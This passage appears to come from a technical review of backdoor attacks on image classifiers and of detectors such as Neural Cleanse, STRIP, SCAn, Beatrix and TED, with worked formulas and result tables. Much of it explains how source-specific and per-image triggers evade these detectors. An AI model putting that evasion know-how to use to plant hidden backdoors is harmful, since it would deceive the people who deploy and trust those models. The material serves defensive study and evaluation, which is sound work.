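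Triggers that change with the image seem harder to learn than fixed ones. *Towards Sample-specific Backdoor Attack with Clean Labels via Attribute Trigger* (2023) compared WaNet, an attack that slightly warps each image, with three versions that used a fixed pattern. The fixed versions had higher success rates at every level of poisoning. The table above does not show this difficulty, perhaps because the attackers had plenty of poisoned data. The noise attack poisoned 10% of the training images, although 2% was enough for a success rate above 95%.

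### A generator compared with a search for natural objects

SNAFUE, which searches for natural photos to paste into images, also automates making triggers, but it gives its user something quite different.

| | SNAFUE | Input-aware generator | Hidden-string noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the victim | Weights of a finished network | Control of the whole training | Some training images and their labels |
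| Attacking a new image | Paste in a photo found earlier | Run the generator on the image | Run the encoder on the image |
| What a person sees | A recognisable object | An unnatural-looking pattern | Faint noise over the whole image |
| Description in words | Often possible, such as "a cat" | None | None |

The generators have success rates above 99%, whereas few of SNAFUE's patches reached even 50%. Nguyen and Tran's generator takes less than 3 milliseconds per image, and the noise encoder takes 0.2 seconds. But the attacker needs the image before computing its trigger, so a sticker prepared in advance would not work, and the attack normally has to happen between the camera and the classifier.

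The noise is also larger than the word "invisible" suggests. On ImageNet, the largest change to a pixel was about 83 brightness levels out of 255, compared with limits of 8 to 32 for the poisons in *Witches' Brew*. The poisoned images may still look natural, as the researchers maintain, because people overlook scattered changes in a detailed picture.

Someone reading SNAFUE's results can often name the object causing the misclassification and test that claim with a new photo of it. By contrast, only the generator fully describes a generated trigger. Such a trigger also reveals very little about what the classifier learned from ordinary images, since the attacker trained the classifier to respond to it.

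### How the older attacks hold up

Nguyen and Tran's attack and the noise attack both evaded the main detectors of 2020, according to their developers. Newer detectors such as Beatrix, which analyses how activations vary together, take such triggers into account, but tests of these triggers remain uncommon. Abad and colleagues reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences and found that most evaluations used simple, visible patches. Over 73% of the defences were tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10, and only about 20% of the papers used ImageNet.

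Recent repair methods can remove the input-aware backdoor almost completely. In *Rethinking Backdoor Repair Evaluation*, Song, Song and colleagues (2026) repaired a network trained on CIFAR-100 with D3, a method that pushes the network's weights away from their backdoored values. The attack success rate fell to 0.05% and overall accuracy rose by 0.72 percentage points, but the worst-affected class lost 24 to 26 points of accuracy in each of three runs. A loss of 25 points in one class out of 100 lowers overall accuracy by only a quarter of a point, so small gains in other classes can hide it.

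A defence can also look harmless, or even beneficial, because the attack had already lowered the network's accuracy. *TARE* (2026) examined published results from *BackdoorBench* (2024), a common test bed with 11,492 pairings of attacks and defences. Fine-tuning raised accuracy in networks that an attack had damaged and left it roughly unchanged in undamaged ones. The networks with the attack listed as SSBA were among the undamaged ones, so its results are less open to this distortion.

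Ordinary image compression can weaken some of the subtler triggers. In *Backdoor Attacks under Lossy Compression* (2026), WaNet's success rate on compressed CIFAR-10 images ranged from 14% to 78%, depending on the network and the type of compression. Nguyen and Tran had found that their own, more conspicuous triggers succeeded more than 99% of the time on blurred images, even when clean accuracy fell to 35%. They do not report how many blurred images without a trigger were also classified as the target class, so part of that success may be due to the blurring.

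Recent methods have made single-image poisoning easier to detect. *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks* (2025) used a statistical test to detect gradient matching on CIFAR-10, in experiments on 100 pairs of clean and poisoned networks. *SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026) compares each training image with a small set of images that an expert has confirmed as clean or poisoned. On CIFAR-10, it found at least 480 of 500 poisons made by feature collision, bullseye polytope or gradient matching. It discarded less than 2% of the training data and kept the attack success rate at or below 5%.

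The first few poisons are hard to find. Han and colleagues cite a study in which 48 professional annotators missed more than 86% of poisons that had altered pixels but correct labels. A defender may have to wait until an attack succeeds, then work backwards from the misclassified image to find the poisons.

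## Why common detectors miss a trigger tied to one class

Neural Cleanse, STRIP, SentiNet, Activation Clustering and ABS, five well-known backdoor detectors from 2018 and 2019, all depend to some degree on the assumption that the trigger determines the classifier's output whatever else the image shows. Tang and colleagues call this the trigger's dominance. The assumption holds for a universal trigger but fails for a source-specific one, which also requires features of the source class.

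### Searching for the smallest trigger

*Neural Cleanse*, by Wang, Yao and colleagues, inspects a finished model using some clean images. It relies on the idea that a backdoor is a shortcut into the target class. If a small sticker sends every image to that class, a change no larger than the sticker can move any image there. Moving every image into some other class should take a much larger change.

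The program treats each class in turn as the possible target t and searches for the mask k and pattern d that minimise

CE(F(A(x)), t) + λ·|k|

over clean images x from all classes. As before, A(x) is the stamped image, F the classifier and CE the cross-entropy. |k| is the sum of the mask's values, so an opaque square of 4 by 4 pixels has a size of 16. The program adjusts λ during the search so that the trigger works on more than 99% of the images.

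The search yields one mask per class, and the program then checks whether any mask is suspiciously small. It finds the median mask size, measures how far each size is from it, and takes the median of those distances, called the median absolute deviation (MAD). A class with mask size s has the anomaly index

|s − median| / (1.4826 × MAD)

Suppose five classes have masks of size 20, 90, 100, 110 and 120. The median is 100, the distances from it are 80, 10, 0, 10 and 20, and the MAD is 10. The smallest mask has an index of 80/14.826, or 5.4. Wang and colleagues treat a class as backdoored if its mask is smaller than the median and its index is above 2.

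Wang and colleagues compared six backdoored models with their clean versions. Every backdoored model had an index above 3, and every clean one had an index below 2. The trigger on the traffic signs was a white square of size 16, and the method recovered a mask of size 14.7 in the same place. The method was less precise on a face-recognition model with 1,283 classes, where it found the right class but also flagged 23 others.

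A source-specific trigger defeats the search because the program pools images from all classes. Take 43 equally common classes and a trigger that sends 98% of the source class to the target, along with 4.7% of the other 41 non-target classes. These are the rates Tang and colleagues measured with 1% cover images. The trigger's success rate over all non-target images is

(98 + 41 × 4.7) / 42 ≈ 7%

The optimiser has to find a trigger that works on more than 99% of the images, but the planted one works on only 7%. It must therefore change the labels of images from the remaining 41 classes in some other way, as it would for a class without a backdoor, so the resulting mask is likely to be about as large as those for the other classes. The planted trigger might still help a little, since the cross-entropy also falls when the target class becomes more probable without becoming the top prediction.

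Tang and colleagues tested what share of all images a trigger must work on before Neural Cleanse detects it. They ran the program on five models for which this share differed. The recovered mask shrank as the share rose, and at 50% it was smaller than three-quarters of the masks for non-target classes. They count this as an outlier, but a quarter of the non-target classes have masks that small, so the standard is looser than an index of 2. Reliable detection may therefore require a share well above 50%.

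### Moving the trigger to other images

STRIP and SentiNet check images as they arrive. Both combine a suspicious image, or part of it, with other images to see whether the trigger still works.

STRIP makes up to 100 copies of the incoming image and blends each with a different clean image, chosen at random. For each blend, it calculates the entropy

H = −Σ p_i·log2(p_i)

where p_i is the probability the classifier gives to class i, and then averages H over all the blends. The entropy is 0 if the classifier is certain of one class and 1 if it divides the probability evenly between two. Blending usually makes a classifier less certain, so a clean image should have a high average. A universal trigger keeps sending the blends to the target class with high confidence, so the average stays close to 0. Strictly speaking, the formula measures uncertainty about each blend. It does not measure whether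 the labels differ from one blend to the next, although *STRIP* describes the method in those terms too.

The defender sets the threshold using only clean images, for example at the entropy below which 1% of them fall. With that threshold, STRIP missed none of the 2,000 triggered images in its developers' tests on CIFAR-10 or on German traffic signs. On MNIST digits, it missed 1.85% of the images that had a small square as the trigger. Ten blends were enough for traffic signs, and they added about 6 milliseconds to a classification that took 4.6 milliseconds.

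Blending a triggered stop sign with another sign weakens the stop sign's features. Unlike a universal trigger, a source-specific trigger needs those features to work, so the classifier becomes uncertain, as it would with a clean image.

*SentiNet* (Chou, Tramèr and Pellegrino, 2018) instead cuts out the suspicious part of the image. It first draws a heat map of the regions that contributed most to the label. This map may also cover part of the real object, so SentiNet classifies segments of the image separately to find other classes that might be present, and subtracts from the map the regions that support them. It then pastes what remains onto 100 clean test images and counts how many receive the suspicious label.

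A large pasted region can change labels just by covering part of the image. As a control, the program fills the same region with random noise and records the classifier's average confidence. A trigger should change the label of many images, while noise in the same place should leave the classifier confident. The program plots the rate of label changes against the average confidence under noise for clean images, fits a curve around these points, and flags any new image that lies well outside it.

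SentiNet detected 365 of 368 successful attacks on a backdoored face-recognition model. It also detected 333 of 338 attacks that used Brown and colleagues' "toaster" patch on a network with no backdoor. It did worse on a road-sign network that Gu and colleagues had backdoored, catching 85% of the attacks and wrongly flagging 13% of clean images. Chou and colleagues attribute this to coarse heat maps. Another possible reason is that the poisoned training images were all stop signs, so the trigger may have been less effective when pasted onto other signs.

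The pasting test depends on the trigger's dominance. At the rates in the example above, a source-specific trigger pasted onto random signs would change about 7% of their labels, and a piece of an ordinary sign might change nearly as many.

### Looking for traces inside the network

Activation Clustering searches the training data for poisoned images and needs no images known to be clean. In *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018) train a network on the suspect data, then run the same data through it and record its representation of each image. They group the representations by label, reduce each to ten numbers, and split every class into two clusters with the k-means algorithm.

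The algorithm always returns two clusters, even for a clean class, so the defender has to decide whether either contains poison. One clue is their relative size. In these experiments, clean classes split no more unevenly than 70 to 30, while a class with 15% poison usually split 85 to 15. Another clue is the silhouette score, which measures how cleanly the clusters separate. Chen and colleagues got the best results from a slower test. They trained a new network without the suspect cluster, then used it to classify the images they had left out. If the network assigns more of those images to some other class than to their labelled class, the cluster is probably poisoned. The method identified almost all the poisoned digits and every poisoned road sign.

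This detector does not need a trigger that works on images from every class, so dominance matters less to it than to the other detectors. Chen and colleagues took their poisoned images from one or a few source classes, and they argue that such images stand out because the network still detects source-class features in them. However, the detector relies on triggered images having different representations from genuine members of the target class, and cover images remove much of that difference.

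ABS (artificial brain stimulation) examines individual neurons in a trained model. According to Qiu and colleagues, it runs a clean image through the network, varies one neuron's activation while holding the others in its layer fixed, and records how each class's score changes. It then selects the ten neurons most likely to be compromised, which are those that can greatly raise the score of one particular class. For each of these, it reconstructs a trigger and tries it on other clean images. The published code reports a backdoor if the trigger succeeds on more than 88% of them.

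*ABS* (Liu, Lee and colleagues, 2019) reports detection rates above 90% in most cases with only one clean image per class. But the method assumes that one neuron, or a few, can produce the target label whatever the input. A source-specific backdoor may need several neurons to respond to the trigger and the source class together. Even if ABS found the right neuron, the reconstructed trigger would have to work on images from other classes.

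### What happened when the source class mattered

To test Neural Cleanse, Tang and colleagues planted source-specific triggers in 1,376 traffic-sign models, one for each combination of 43 target classes, four triggers and eight trigger positions. At the standard threshold of 2, Neural Cleanse flagged 89 of the 1,376 target classes, a recall of 6.5%. It also flagged 3,096 non-target classes, so only 2.8% of its alarms were correct.

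These results are barely better than chance. Picking classes at random would be right 2.3% of the time. Neural Cleanse flagged 5.4% of the ordinary classes, nearly the same rate as for the real targets.

Tang and colleagues set each detector's threshold so that it caught 95% of the attacks, then measured its false-alarm rate. A detector that guessed at random would have to flag 95% of everything to catch 95% of the attacks, so a false-alarm rate near 95% means the detector does no better than chance.

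| Detector | Traffic signs, universal trigger | Traffic signs, source-specific trigger | CIFAR-10, universal trigger | CIFAR-10, source-specific trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 9.4% | 95.3% | 5.4% | 92.5% |
| Activation Clustering | 0% | 77.5% | 0% | 21.1% |
| SentiNet | 0.08% | 82.6% | 0% | 85.9% |
| STRIP | 1.82% | 75.4% | 0% | 21.6% |
| STRIP, source class known | Not reported | 54.2% | Not reported | 11.3% |
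| ABS | Not tested | Not tested | Not reported | 64.3% |

The rates measure different things because STRIP and SentiNet test single images, Neural Cleanse and Activation Clustering test classes, and ABS tests whole models. STRIP's rate of 75.4% means that a system using it would block about three out of four ordinary traffic signs.

Two of the detectors were tested with information that a real defender would not have. Tang and colleagues gave SentiNet the exact position of the trigger, so a poor heat map cannot explain its failure. They also ran a version of STRIP that blended incoming images only with images from the source class. Its false alarm rate on traffic signs was still 54.2%, probably because superimposing two stop signs damages the features of both.

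### Whether the tests were fair

Tang and colleagues designed the attack and proposed their own detector, so they had an interest in seeing the older ones fail. Their results for universal triggers are the best evidence that they tested the older detectors fairly. They ran the original code for Neural Cleanse and STRIP and wrote their own version of Activation Clustering, and every detector with a reported figure did well on universal triggers but not on source-specific ones. Badly configured detectors would probably have failed on both.

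I have more doubts about two of the individual results, one of which concerns Activation Clustering.

Tang and colleagues say they judged the clusters by their silhouette scores, although Chen and colleagues had found retraining more reliable. In Chen and colleagues' test on warning signs, the silhouette score was 0.09 both with and without poison, while retraining produced the correct result. Retraining might have reduced the false alarms here too, but it would have helped little if both clusters contained a mix of clean and poisoned images.

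ABS's failure to detect the source-specific attack on CIFAR-10 is weak evidence about source-specific triggers in particular. The attack used 1,000 attack images, about 2% of the data, and ABS might also have missed a universal trigger planted with so few. Tang and colleagues say that ABS handled universal triggers well but give no figures. Qiu and colleagues, who tested only universal triggers, found that ABS detected backdoors when half of the training images were poisoned but missed them at 11%, even though the attacks succeeded more than 99% of the time.

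Qiu and colleagues also found that Neural Cleanse often fails even when used as intended. They tested it with four large networks on two datasets, and it distinguished the clean model from the backdoored one in only one of the eight cases. One of the researchers, Yansong Gao, had worked on STRIP, a rival detector. Their experiments show that these detectors can fail for reasons unrelated to the source class, but do not confirm the results in the table.

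More direct support comes from the detectors' own developers. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the standard version of their method, Neural Cleanse, would struggle with triggers that work on only some classes, and suggest searching each pair of classes separately. *STRIP* includes a test on CIFAR-10 with seven source classes. The trigger succeeded on 98.2% of images from those classes, but on only 19.7% of ships and 12.4% of trucks, two of the non-source classes. The entropies of clean and triggered images looked different, but a defender would have needed examples of triggered images to use that difference. The paper concludes that STRIP is not effective against source-specific triggers, and says the same of Neural Cleanse and SentiNet.

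*On Evaluating Neural Network Backdoor Defenses* (2020) reports a separate test of a related attack it calls "AAA". The name probably stands for an all-to-all attack, where the trigger works on every class but the wrong label depends on the image's true class. Neural Cleanse failed to detect this attack, and STRIP missed 99.2% of triggered images when set to reject 3% of clean ones. Neural Cleanse did detect a Post-it note trigger with a single target class, as expected from its design.

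In an independent test of Activation Clustering, *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World* (2020) used real objects as triggers. The detector had false positive rates of 58% to 74% and missed 35% to 76% of the poisoned data. Clean and triggered images produced highly correlated activations, so their representations can be hard to separate even without cover images.

Together, these studies make it very likely that Neural Cleanse and STRIP do badly against source-specific triggers. None of them repeats the attack by Tang and colleagues, so the exact percentages come from only one research group.

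### Why the number of classes matters

STRIP and Activation Clustering did much better on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, than on the 43 classes of traffic signs. Their false-alarm rates of about 21% are still too high for most uses, and STRIP's advantage disappears if the defender wants to catch more attacks. STRIP's false-alarm rate rises to 71.8% at 99% detection and 95.7% at 99.5%, while Activation Clustering's levels off at 47.8%.

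Tang and colleagues attribute STRIP's result to the images it uses for blending. If it draws 100 images evenly from ten classes, about ten come from the source class, compared with two or three if there are 43 classes. Blending with source-class images preserves more of the source features, so the trigger is more likely to keep working. This is probably only part of the explanation, because with fewer classes a clean image is also blended with more images of its own class, and those blends should be easy to classify too.

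The proportion of poisoned images may affect how well Activation Clustering works, because it looks for a poisoned minority within a class. The attack on traffic signs added 800 images to a target class that would have about 900 if all classes were the same size, so nearly half of the class was poisoned. On CIFAR-10, the attack added 1,000 images to 5,000 genuine ones, so only a sixth was poisoned. This makes the poison harder to detect in the traffic signs, although the detector gave no false alarms there against universal triggers.

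A detector that pools classes should also do better when there are fewer of them. With the success rates from the earlier example, the trigger would work on 15% of all non-target images with ten classes and 51% with three. Ten classes are evidently still too many for Neural Cleanse, which had a 92.5% false-alarm rate on CIFAR-10.

With only two classes, universal and source-specific triggers are the same, because every non-target image belongs to the source class. The search for a small mask could then succeed, but the outlier test would still fail. Qiu and colleagues prove that two masks of different sizes are always equally far from their median, so the anomaly index is 1/1.4826, or 0.67, however small one of them is. Neural Cleanse would therefore pass every two-class model as clean.

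## Detecting source-specific triggers in training data and incoming images

Cover images lead a network to represent triggered source images much like genuine members of the target class. A detector that examines only the target class's final representations therefore has little evidence to separate the two. SCAn addresses this by comparing the target class with all the others, while Beatrix and TED examine activations from earlier layers.

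### How SCAn splits a class in two

Tang and colleagues designed SCAn (statistical contamination analyser) to find poisoned classes in training data, including those that contain attack images from TaCT, their own source-specific attack. They assume that each representation is the sum of two independent parts:

r = μ + ε

μ is the identity of the class and is the same for all its images. ε is the variation of the individual image. In face recognition, μ might reflect the shape of a person's face, and ε the pose, lighting and expression. They also assume that ε follows the same distribution in every class, since people have different faces but smile in much the same way. The defender can then learn from all the classes what normal variation looks like, and use this to examine any one of them.

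If both assumptions hold, the representations of a clean class form one cloud around a single centre. Those of a poisoned target class form two clouds of the same shape with different centres, one for its genuine images and one for the triggered images from the source class. The clouds may overlap too much for ordinary clustering to separate them, but knowing their shape in advance makes them much easier to separate.

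SCAn first estimates two covariance matrices from clean images. S_ε describes how representations vary within a class, and S_μ describes how identities vary between classes. Because nobody can observe μ and ε separately, the program uses an expectation-maximisation algorithm. It guesses the two matrices, uses them to divide each representation into identity and variation, recalculates the matrices from the result, and repeats. In one dimension, the estimated identity of a class with m images works out as

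μ = m·S_μ / (m·S_μ + S_ε) × the average representation

With hundreds of images, this is nearly the class average. With six images, about the number per person in MegaFace, it is 6/7 of the average if S_μ and S_ε are equal.

The program then splits each class in the training data into two groups. It starts with a random split, finds the centre of each group, moves each image to the group with the nearer centre, and repeats these last two steps until the groups stop changing. It measures distance relative to S_ε, so a difference of 3 counts for more in a direction where clean images typically vary by 1 than in one where they typically vary by 10.

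Finally, SCAn calculates how much better two centres fit the class than one:

J = Σ [ (r − μ)ᵀS_ε⁻¹(r − μ) − (r − μ_j)ᵀS_ε⁻¹(r − μ_j) ]

Here μ is the single centre and μ_j is the centre of r's group. Each half of the expression is a squared distance, so J is the total reduction in squared distance from using two centres instead of one. J also equals twice the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the data are with two groups than with one.

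Suppose a class has 80 clean images with representations at 0 and 20 triggered images at 3, in one dimension and with a variance of 1. To keep the arithmetic simple, the points have no spread of their own. A single centre would lie at 0.6, and the squared distances from it add up to

80 × 0.6² + 20 × 2.4² = 28.8 + 115.2 = 144

With centres at 0 and 3, all the distances are zero, so J = 144. More generally, J = n·p·(1 − p)·d², where n is the number of images, p is the share that carry the trigger, and d is the distance between the centres.

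A clean class also has a positive J, because two centres always fit at least as well as one. For 100 clean points from a normal distribution with variance 1, splitting them at the mean gives a J of about 64. SCAn therefore looks for classes whose J is unusual compared with the rest. It calculates an index, J*, from each class's J in the same way that Neural Cleanse calculates its anomaly index from mask size.

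If four clean classes have J values of 60, 62, 64 and 66, and the poisoned class has 144, the median is 64 and the MAD is 2. The poisoned class then has a J* of 80/(1.4826 × 2), or about 27. SCAn flags any class with a J* above exp(2), which is about 7.39. Tang and colleagues first standardise J by its degrees of freedom, but this doesn't change J* if every class has the same degrees of freedom. J grows with the number of images, so a large clean class might look suspicious in a dataset whose classes differ greatly in size.

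### How well SCAn works

Tang and colleagues tested SCAn on 1,376 traffic-sign models with source-specific backdoors, using 1,000 clean images to estimate the covariances. With the threshold set to catch 95% of the poisoned classes, it wrongly flagged 0.15% of the clean ones, far fewer than Neural Cleanse or Activation Clustering. On 320 CIFAR-10 models, SCAn had no false positives, even with the threshold set to catch 99.5% of the attacks. It also found the target class on ImageNet and MegaFace with each of four triggers.

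SCAn's need for clean images does not seem hard to meet. In one series of tests, 0.3% of the dataset was enough. SCAn still worked when the attacker had contaminated up to 17% of the supposedly clean images in each class.

Backdoors are harder to detect when a model contains several. With clean images equal to 1% of the training set, SCAn began to miss some target classes when the attacker planted eight or more triggers, each with its own target. Increasing the clean data to 18% of the dataset was enough to detect attacks on 21 of the 43 traffic-sign classes. Once more than half of the classes are targets, the median itself comes from a poisoned class, so the comparison no longer works. On ImageNet, however, planting so many triggers reduced the model's accuracy from 76.3% to 71.1% and the attack success rate from 99.3% to 58.4%.

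A clean class can also contain two natural groups. In MegaFace, the classes for people with both baby and adult photos had a higher J* than other clean classes, though still well below that of the poisoned ones. A dataset with more mixed classes, such as one that puts several different objects under one label, might produce more false alarms.

SCAn can also check incoming images. For each new image, it updates the split of the predicted class into two groups. It flags the image if the class's J* is above the threshold and the image falls in the group with fewer clean images. On traffic signs, the false-alarm rate was 0.32% at a 95% detection rate and 1.82% at 99.5%.

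These rates apply only after enough attacks have taken place. Tang and colleagues estimate that SCAn needs about 50 triggered images before it can reliably detect more. If each one lets an intruder through a door, about 50 intruders would get in before detection became reliable. SCAn needs this many because a few triggered images barely raise J. A single one among the 80 clean images in the example would give a J of about 9, far less than a clean class gets from its ordinary spread.

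An independent test gave much lower detection rates than Tang and colleagues found. *CASSOCK* ran SCAn on 100 poisoned datasets for each task, using an ordinary source-specific attack with cover images. SCAn detected 64% of the CIFAR-10 datasets and 61% of the traffic-sign datasets. The *CASSOCK* researchers wanted to show that their own attacks were harder to detect than this baseline, so they had no obvious reason to understate SCAn's detection rate on it. They reported no false-alarm rate for clean datasets.

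Part of the gap may come from the number of attack images. *CASSOCK* poisoned 5% of the source class, or 250 images on CIFAR-10, while Tang and colleagues used 1,000. At the same distance between the centres, having fewer attack images makes J about 3.5 times smaller. On the traffic signs, J would be roughly ten times smaller if all the classes were the same size. The number of images can't explain the whole gap, because SCAn did almost equally well on the two tasks.

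Later attacks designed to evade detectors have cut SCAn's detection rate to 3% or less. Sun and colleagues report that Isolate Trigger, which inspects the model instead of the data, still detects these attacks.

SCAn may also help detect poisoning aimed at a single image. Tang and colleagues added 70 poisons of the kind Shafahi and colleagues developed to the dog photos in a dataset of dogs and fish. J was far higher for the dogs than for the fish. J* is always 0.67 when there are only two classes, so they had to compare the raw J values. A defender would need another way to decide what counts as high.

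### Beatrix and triggers that change with the image

SCAn depends on clean and triggered images having different average representations. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2022) argue in *The "Beatrix" Resurrections* that this difference largely disappears when an attack computes a separate trigger for each image. They also question the assumption that representations follow a normal distribution. In a network they tested with such a backdoor, about 60% of individual features were not normally distributed.

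Their detector, Beatrix, measures which features activate together. A layer of a convolutional network has many channels, each of which records how strongly one feature is present at each position in the image. If v is a table with one row per channel and one column per position, the Gram matrix is

G = v·vᵀ

The Gram matrix entry for two channels is large if both are active at the same positions. Suppose an image has only two positions. In a clean image, channel A has activations (2, 0) and channel B has (0, 2). In a triggered image, both have (2, 0). Each channel averages 1 in both images, so a detector that uses only the averages cannot distinguish them. But the Gram entry for A and B is 2×0 + 0×2 = 0 in the clean image and 2×2 + 0×0 = 4 in the triggered one.

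Beatrix also computes higher-order versions by raising the activations to a power p before multiplying them, then taking the p-th root. This gives more weight to the strongest activations. Ma and colleagues found that orders above the fourth added little.

For each class, the program records the median and the median absolute deviation (MAD) of every Gram entry over a few clean images. An entry of a new image counts as normal if it lies within 10 MADs of the median. For any other entry, the program calculates how far the value lies outside that range, as a proportion of the limit. The average over all entries is the image's deviation. The defender sets the threshold from held-out clean images, for example so that 95% of them fall below it.

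Beatrix can also identify infected classes. It separates the images assigned to a class into normal and anomalous groups, then tests whether the two groups come from the same distribution, without assuming that either is Gaussian.

Ma and colleagues used Nguyen and Tran's attack, in which each trigger works only on its own image. The table compares the two detectors' F1 scores. F1 = 2PR/(P + R), where P is precision, the share of alarms that are correct, and R is recall, the share of attacks caught.

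| Task | SCAn, universal trigger | SCAn, sample-specific trigger | Beatrix, universal trigger | Beatrix, sample-specific trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding infected traffic-sign classes | 96.2% | 36.9% | 96.8% | 91.1% |
| Finding infected CIFAR-10 classes | 91.4% | 47.1% | 92.7% | 90.9% |
| Checking incoming traffic signs | 91.4% | 75.3% | 98.1% | 99.8% |
| Checking incoming CIFAR-10 images | 93.5% | 33.0% | 97.2% | 97.2% |

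Ma and colleagues write that SCAn's last drop was from 93.5% to 33.5%, but the 33.0% in their table fits the precision and recall they report. They used their own version of SCAn, based on the original code. It did well on universal triggers, so errors in their version are unlikely to explain the low scores.

These tests used 30 clean images per class, but Beatrix could still identify the infected class with as few as eight. It remained effective when up to 16% of the supposedly clean images were contaminated. SCAn took 13.58 seconds per incoming image because it had to recalculate the split each time. Ma and colleagues report 35 microseconds for Beatrix, presumably excluding the classification itself.

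The comparison covers universal and sample-specific triggers, so it does not show how well Beatrix detects one fixed pattern that works on only one class. A source-specific attack blends the trigger with the features of a class but uses the same pattern every time, and that pattern may or may not disturb the Gram matrix as much as the conspicuous patterns that Nguyen and Tran's attack generates.

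### Following an image through the layers

When a network processes an image of a stop sign with a trigger, it may group the image with speed-limit signs by the last layer. Topological evolution dynamics (TED), a method from 2024, looks for signs of this change as the image passes through the layers. Mo, Cheng and colleagues (2025), several of whom helped develop TED, explain and improve it in *TED-LaST*.

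To use TED, the defender first runs a set of clean images through the network and stores their activations at every layer. For each new image, TED sorts the clean images at each layer by their distance from the new one and records the rank of the nearest image from the class the network predicts. The rank is 1 if the nearest clean image belongs to that class, and 30 if 29 images from other classes are closer.

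Two invented examples show what the ranks might look like in a network with five layers. The network labels both images "speed limit".

| Image | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine speed-limit sign | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Stop sign with a trigger | 30 | 55 | 41 | 9 | 1 |

A detector that used only layer 5 could not distinguish the genuine sign from the triggered one. TED uses the whole row as a description of the image's path and trains an outlier detector on the paths of clean images. Mo and colleagues also add up the changes in rank from layer to layer, which gives 3 for the genuine sign and 79 for the triggered one. In their experiments, triggered images had consistently higher totals than genuine members of the target class.

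TED does not need the trigger to work on other images, a requirement that makes STRIP fail against source-specific triggers. Such triggers may even help TED. The network has to recognise the source class before it can apply the attacker's rule, so the image probably stays close to that class for several layers. Mo and colleagues do not test this explanation directly.

### What TED-LaST adds

The original TED trains one outlier detector on clean images from every class, so a triggered image can pass if its path resembles that of some unrelated class. TED-LaST trains a separate detector for each predicted class. When Mo and colleagues added clean images from other classes to a detector's training set, the detector performed worse, and the first added class caused the largest drop.

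TED-LaST also gives more weight to layers that separate the classes well. For each layer, the program links every clean image to its nearest neighbours. It then checks how often the links connect two images that are both inside the class or both outside it, compared with what chance would produce. The measure is modularity, which for these two groups is

Q = [E1/m − (k1/2m)²] + [E2/m − (k2/2m)²]

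Here m is the total number of links, E1 and E2 are the numbers of links within each group, and k1 and k2 are the numbers of link ends in each group. (The formula printed in the paper multiplies E by m instead of dividing, apparently by mistake.) If there are ten links, four within each group and two between them, each group has ten link ends and Q is 0.15 + 0.15 = 0.3. If half of the links were within groups, Q would be 0. TED-LaST rescales these values so that the best layer for a class has weight 1 and the worst has weight 0, then multiplies each rank by the weight of its layer.

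Mo and colleagues tested a backdoor in which one trigger sent images from two source classes to two different targets. They added cover images, which they call "laundry". They also tested a version with a further change that made the backdoor harder to detect. The table gives F1 scores.

| Data | Attack | SCAn | TED | TED-LaST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Source-specific with cover images | 38.5% | 83.3% | 94.6% |
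| CIFAR-10 | The same, made harder to detect | 37.5% | 67.1% | 91.0% |
| Traffic signs | Source-specific with cover images | 93.1% | 97.2% | 97.4% |
| Traffic signs | The same, made harder to detect | 95.2% | 95.1% | 97.2% |

SCAn caught only about a quarter of the triggered CIFAR-10 images, judging by its precision of 83.3% and score of 38.5%. TED caught about 77% of them and TED-LaST about 96%. On the traffic signs, the original TED already caught almost everything, so TED-LaST's changes made little difference. On a set of 100 ImageNet classes, TED-LaST scored about 95% against both versions of the attack.

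TED-LaST scored between 92.9% and 98.0% against two attacks that other researchers had designed to evade detectors, while TED scored between 60.1% and 95.4%.

STRIP, an older detector, scored 94.6% on the CIFAR-10 attack with cover images but only 8.7% on the same attack without them. This is hard to explain, because cover images weaken the trigger's effect on other classes and so should make it harder for STRIP to detect. Mo and colleagues do not discuss the discrepancy, which is a reason to treat single figures in these comparisons with some caution.

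TED-LaST also needs a lot of clean data. Mo and colleagues used 200 images per class, or 8,600 for the 43 traffic signs, which is more than a fifth the size of the training set.

### What TED++ adds

Le, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TED++*, tried to make the method work with 2 to 20 clean images per class. They point out that a rank does not measure absolute distance, so the nearest clean image may belong to the predicted class and still be very far away. This happens more often when there are few clean images.

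TED++ therefore sets a maximum distance at each layer. Le and colleagues picture the clean images of a class as lying inside a tube that runs through the network, with the maximum distance as its radius. With five clean images per class, TED++ takes the three nearest to the new image in each class and finds the largest distance between any two of them. The radius is the largest of these values over all classes. If the nearest clean image from the predicted class is farther from the new image than the radius, TED++ replaces the rank with the worst possible one, the total number of clean images. On CIFAR-10 with five images per class, a rank of 1 would become 50.

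The program then uses principal component analysis to find the main ways in which the paths of clean images vary. It reconstructs the path of each new image from these patterns alone and flags the image if the reconstruction error is too large.

Le and colleagues tested TED++ on TaCT and on SSDT, a source-specific attack that also computes a different trigger for each image. They compared it with STRIP, TED, SCALE-UP and IBD-PSC. SCALE-UP checks whether the prediction stays the same when the pixels are made brighter, and IBD-PSC does the same after amplifying activations inside the network. The table gives the AUROC, the probability that a detector rates a random triggered image as more suspicious than a random clean one. Guessing would score 0.5. TED and TED++ used five clean images per class.

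| Attack | Data | STRIP | SCALE-UP | IBD-PSC | TED | TED++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TaCT | CIFAR-10 | 0.460 | 0.600 | 0.834 | 0.686 | 1.000 |
| TaCT | Traffic signs | 0.425 | 0.497 | 0.488 | 0.844 | 0.917 |
| SSDT | CIFAR-10 | 0.492 | 0.497 | 0.485 | 0.925 | 0.998 |
| SSDT | Traffic signs | 0.511 | 0.510 | 0.531 | 1.000 | 0.958 |
| SSDT | Tiny ImageNet | Not reported | Not reported | 0.335 | 0.756 | 0.792 |

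STRIP and SCALE-UP did little better than guessing on source-specific attacks, and sometimes worse. IBD-PSC scored above 0.95 on ordinary BadNets triggers on all three datasets but failed on most source-specific attacks. TED++ did best in four of the five tests. The original TED beat it on SSDT with traffic signs, including with 2, 10 and 20 clean images per class. TED++'s fixed maximum distance seems to discard some useful information in that case.

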